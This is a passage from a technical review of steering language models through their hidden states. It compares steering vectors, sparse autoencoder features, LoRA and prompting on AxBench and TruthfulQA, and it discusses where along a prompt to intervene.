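| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer together | 0.543 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
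| Direction from a classifier | 0.098 |
| Vector trained to raise the log-probability of example responses | 0.026 |

Prompting the model for the concept scored higher than every steering vector. Its advantage over most of them grew with model size. The prompt's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference vector stayed between 0.16 and 0.32 on both. Stronger vectors always made the models worse at following the instruction, and at the earlier layers, too much strength also made them worse at expressing the concept.

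The vector in the last row performed strikingly poorly, even though it was fitted by gradient descent to make suitable responses more likely. This may be partly because AxBench multiplies each vector by a new strength, which could work badly for a vector already fitted at its own strength. ReFT-r1, which also learns from gradients, did far better.

The sparse autoencoder result may understate how well the method can steer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that these features come close to LoRA on AxBench when labelled examples guide the choice of feature for each concept. Much of the original gap therefore came from poor feature selection. LoRA scored well below prompting, though, so the features still fall short of prompting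 too.

Most AxBench concepts are topics, which are easy to request in a sentence. A model that holds a misconception may not give the right answer just because someone asks for the truth, so steering could have more to offer on TruthfulQA. The GrAInS experiments don't show whether it does. Their prompt already tells the model to avoid common myths, so the 34.15% score reflects some guidance, but GrAInS didn't test whether better instructions would raise it. The Attribution-Guided Decoding results are easier to interpret because every method has the instruction in its prompt, so any gain is beyond what the instruction achieves alone.

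### Whether influential tokens are good places to intervene

The difference between contribution and sensitivity matters for hidden states as well as words. Suppose the target score is tanh(2a) + 0.5b, where a and b are numbers from the hidden states at two positions, with a = 2 and b = 0. Measured from a baseline of zero, a contributes 1.0 and b contributes nothing. Setting a to zero would remove the whole score. But raising a by 1 would add less than 0.001, because tanh has levelled off, while raising b by 1 would add 0.5. The position with the larger contribution is therefore the better place to steer when removing an effect, but not when strengthening it.

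The evidence from GrAInS is consistent with the argument for removing tokens. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted the tokens with the most negative scores, the models' preference for the better answer rose substantially, and deleting the most positive tokens lowered it. This test uses the same likelihood score that the attribution explained, so it confirms that the tokens affect that score but doesn't show that the models would write better answers.

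GrAInS uses the influential tokens only to find a direction, which it then adds at every position. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector at every position gave 59.85% on TruthfulQA, compared with 53.86% when it was added only at the last prompt position. Using only the single best layer still gave 58.97%, so spreading the vector over layers mattered much less than spreading it over positions. None of these variants adds the vector only at the high-scoring tokens, so they don't test whether those tokens are good places to steer.

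AxBench shows that a direction can detect a concept well without steering well. Wu and colleagues measured detection as the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. A classifier's direction and the difference between average hidden states scored almost the same, at 0.940 and 0.942, but the difference vector steered more than twice as well. A direction can separate two kinds of text because it correlates with the concept, even if the later layers make little use of it. Selecting sparse autoencoder features for better detection also slightly lowered their steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

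Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input were poor detectors in the same test, scoring 0.426 and 0.246, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores so far below 0.5 suggest that the sign or the way of combining token scores was wrong, since reversing the sign of the gradient-times-input scores would have given 0.754. Wu and colleagues didn't use either method for steering, so these results aren't evidence against GrAInS.

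The gradient with respect to the hidden states is a more direct guide than an attribution score for adding an effect. It shows where a small change to those states would alter the output most, and in which direction to make it. Steering vectors are rarely small, though, so the gradient's estimate needs testing, as it does for token swaps. A researcher can use the gradient to shortlist a few positions and layers, add vectors of equal length there and at random positions, and compare the model's responses.
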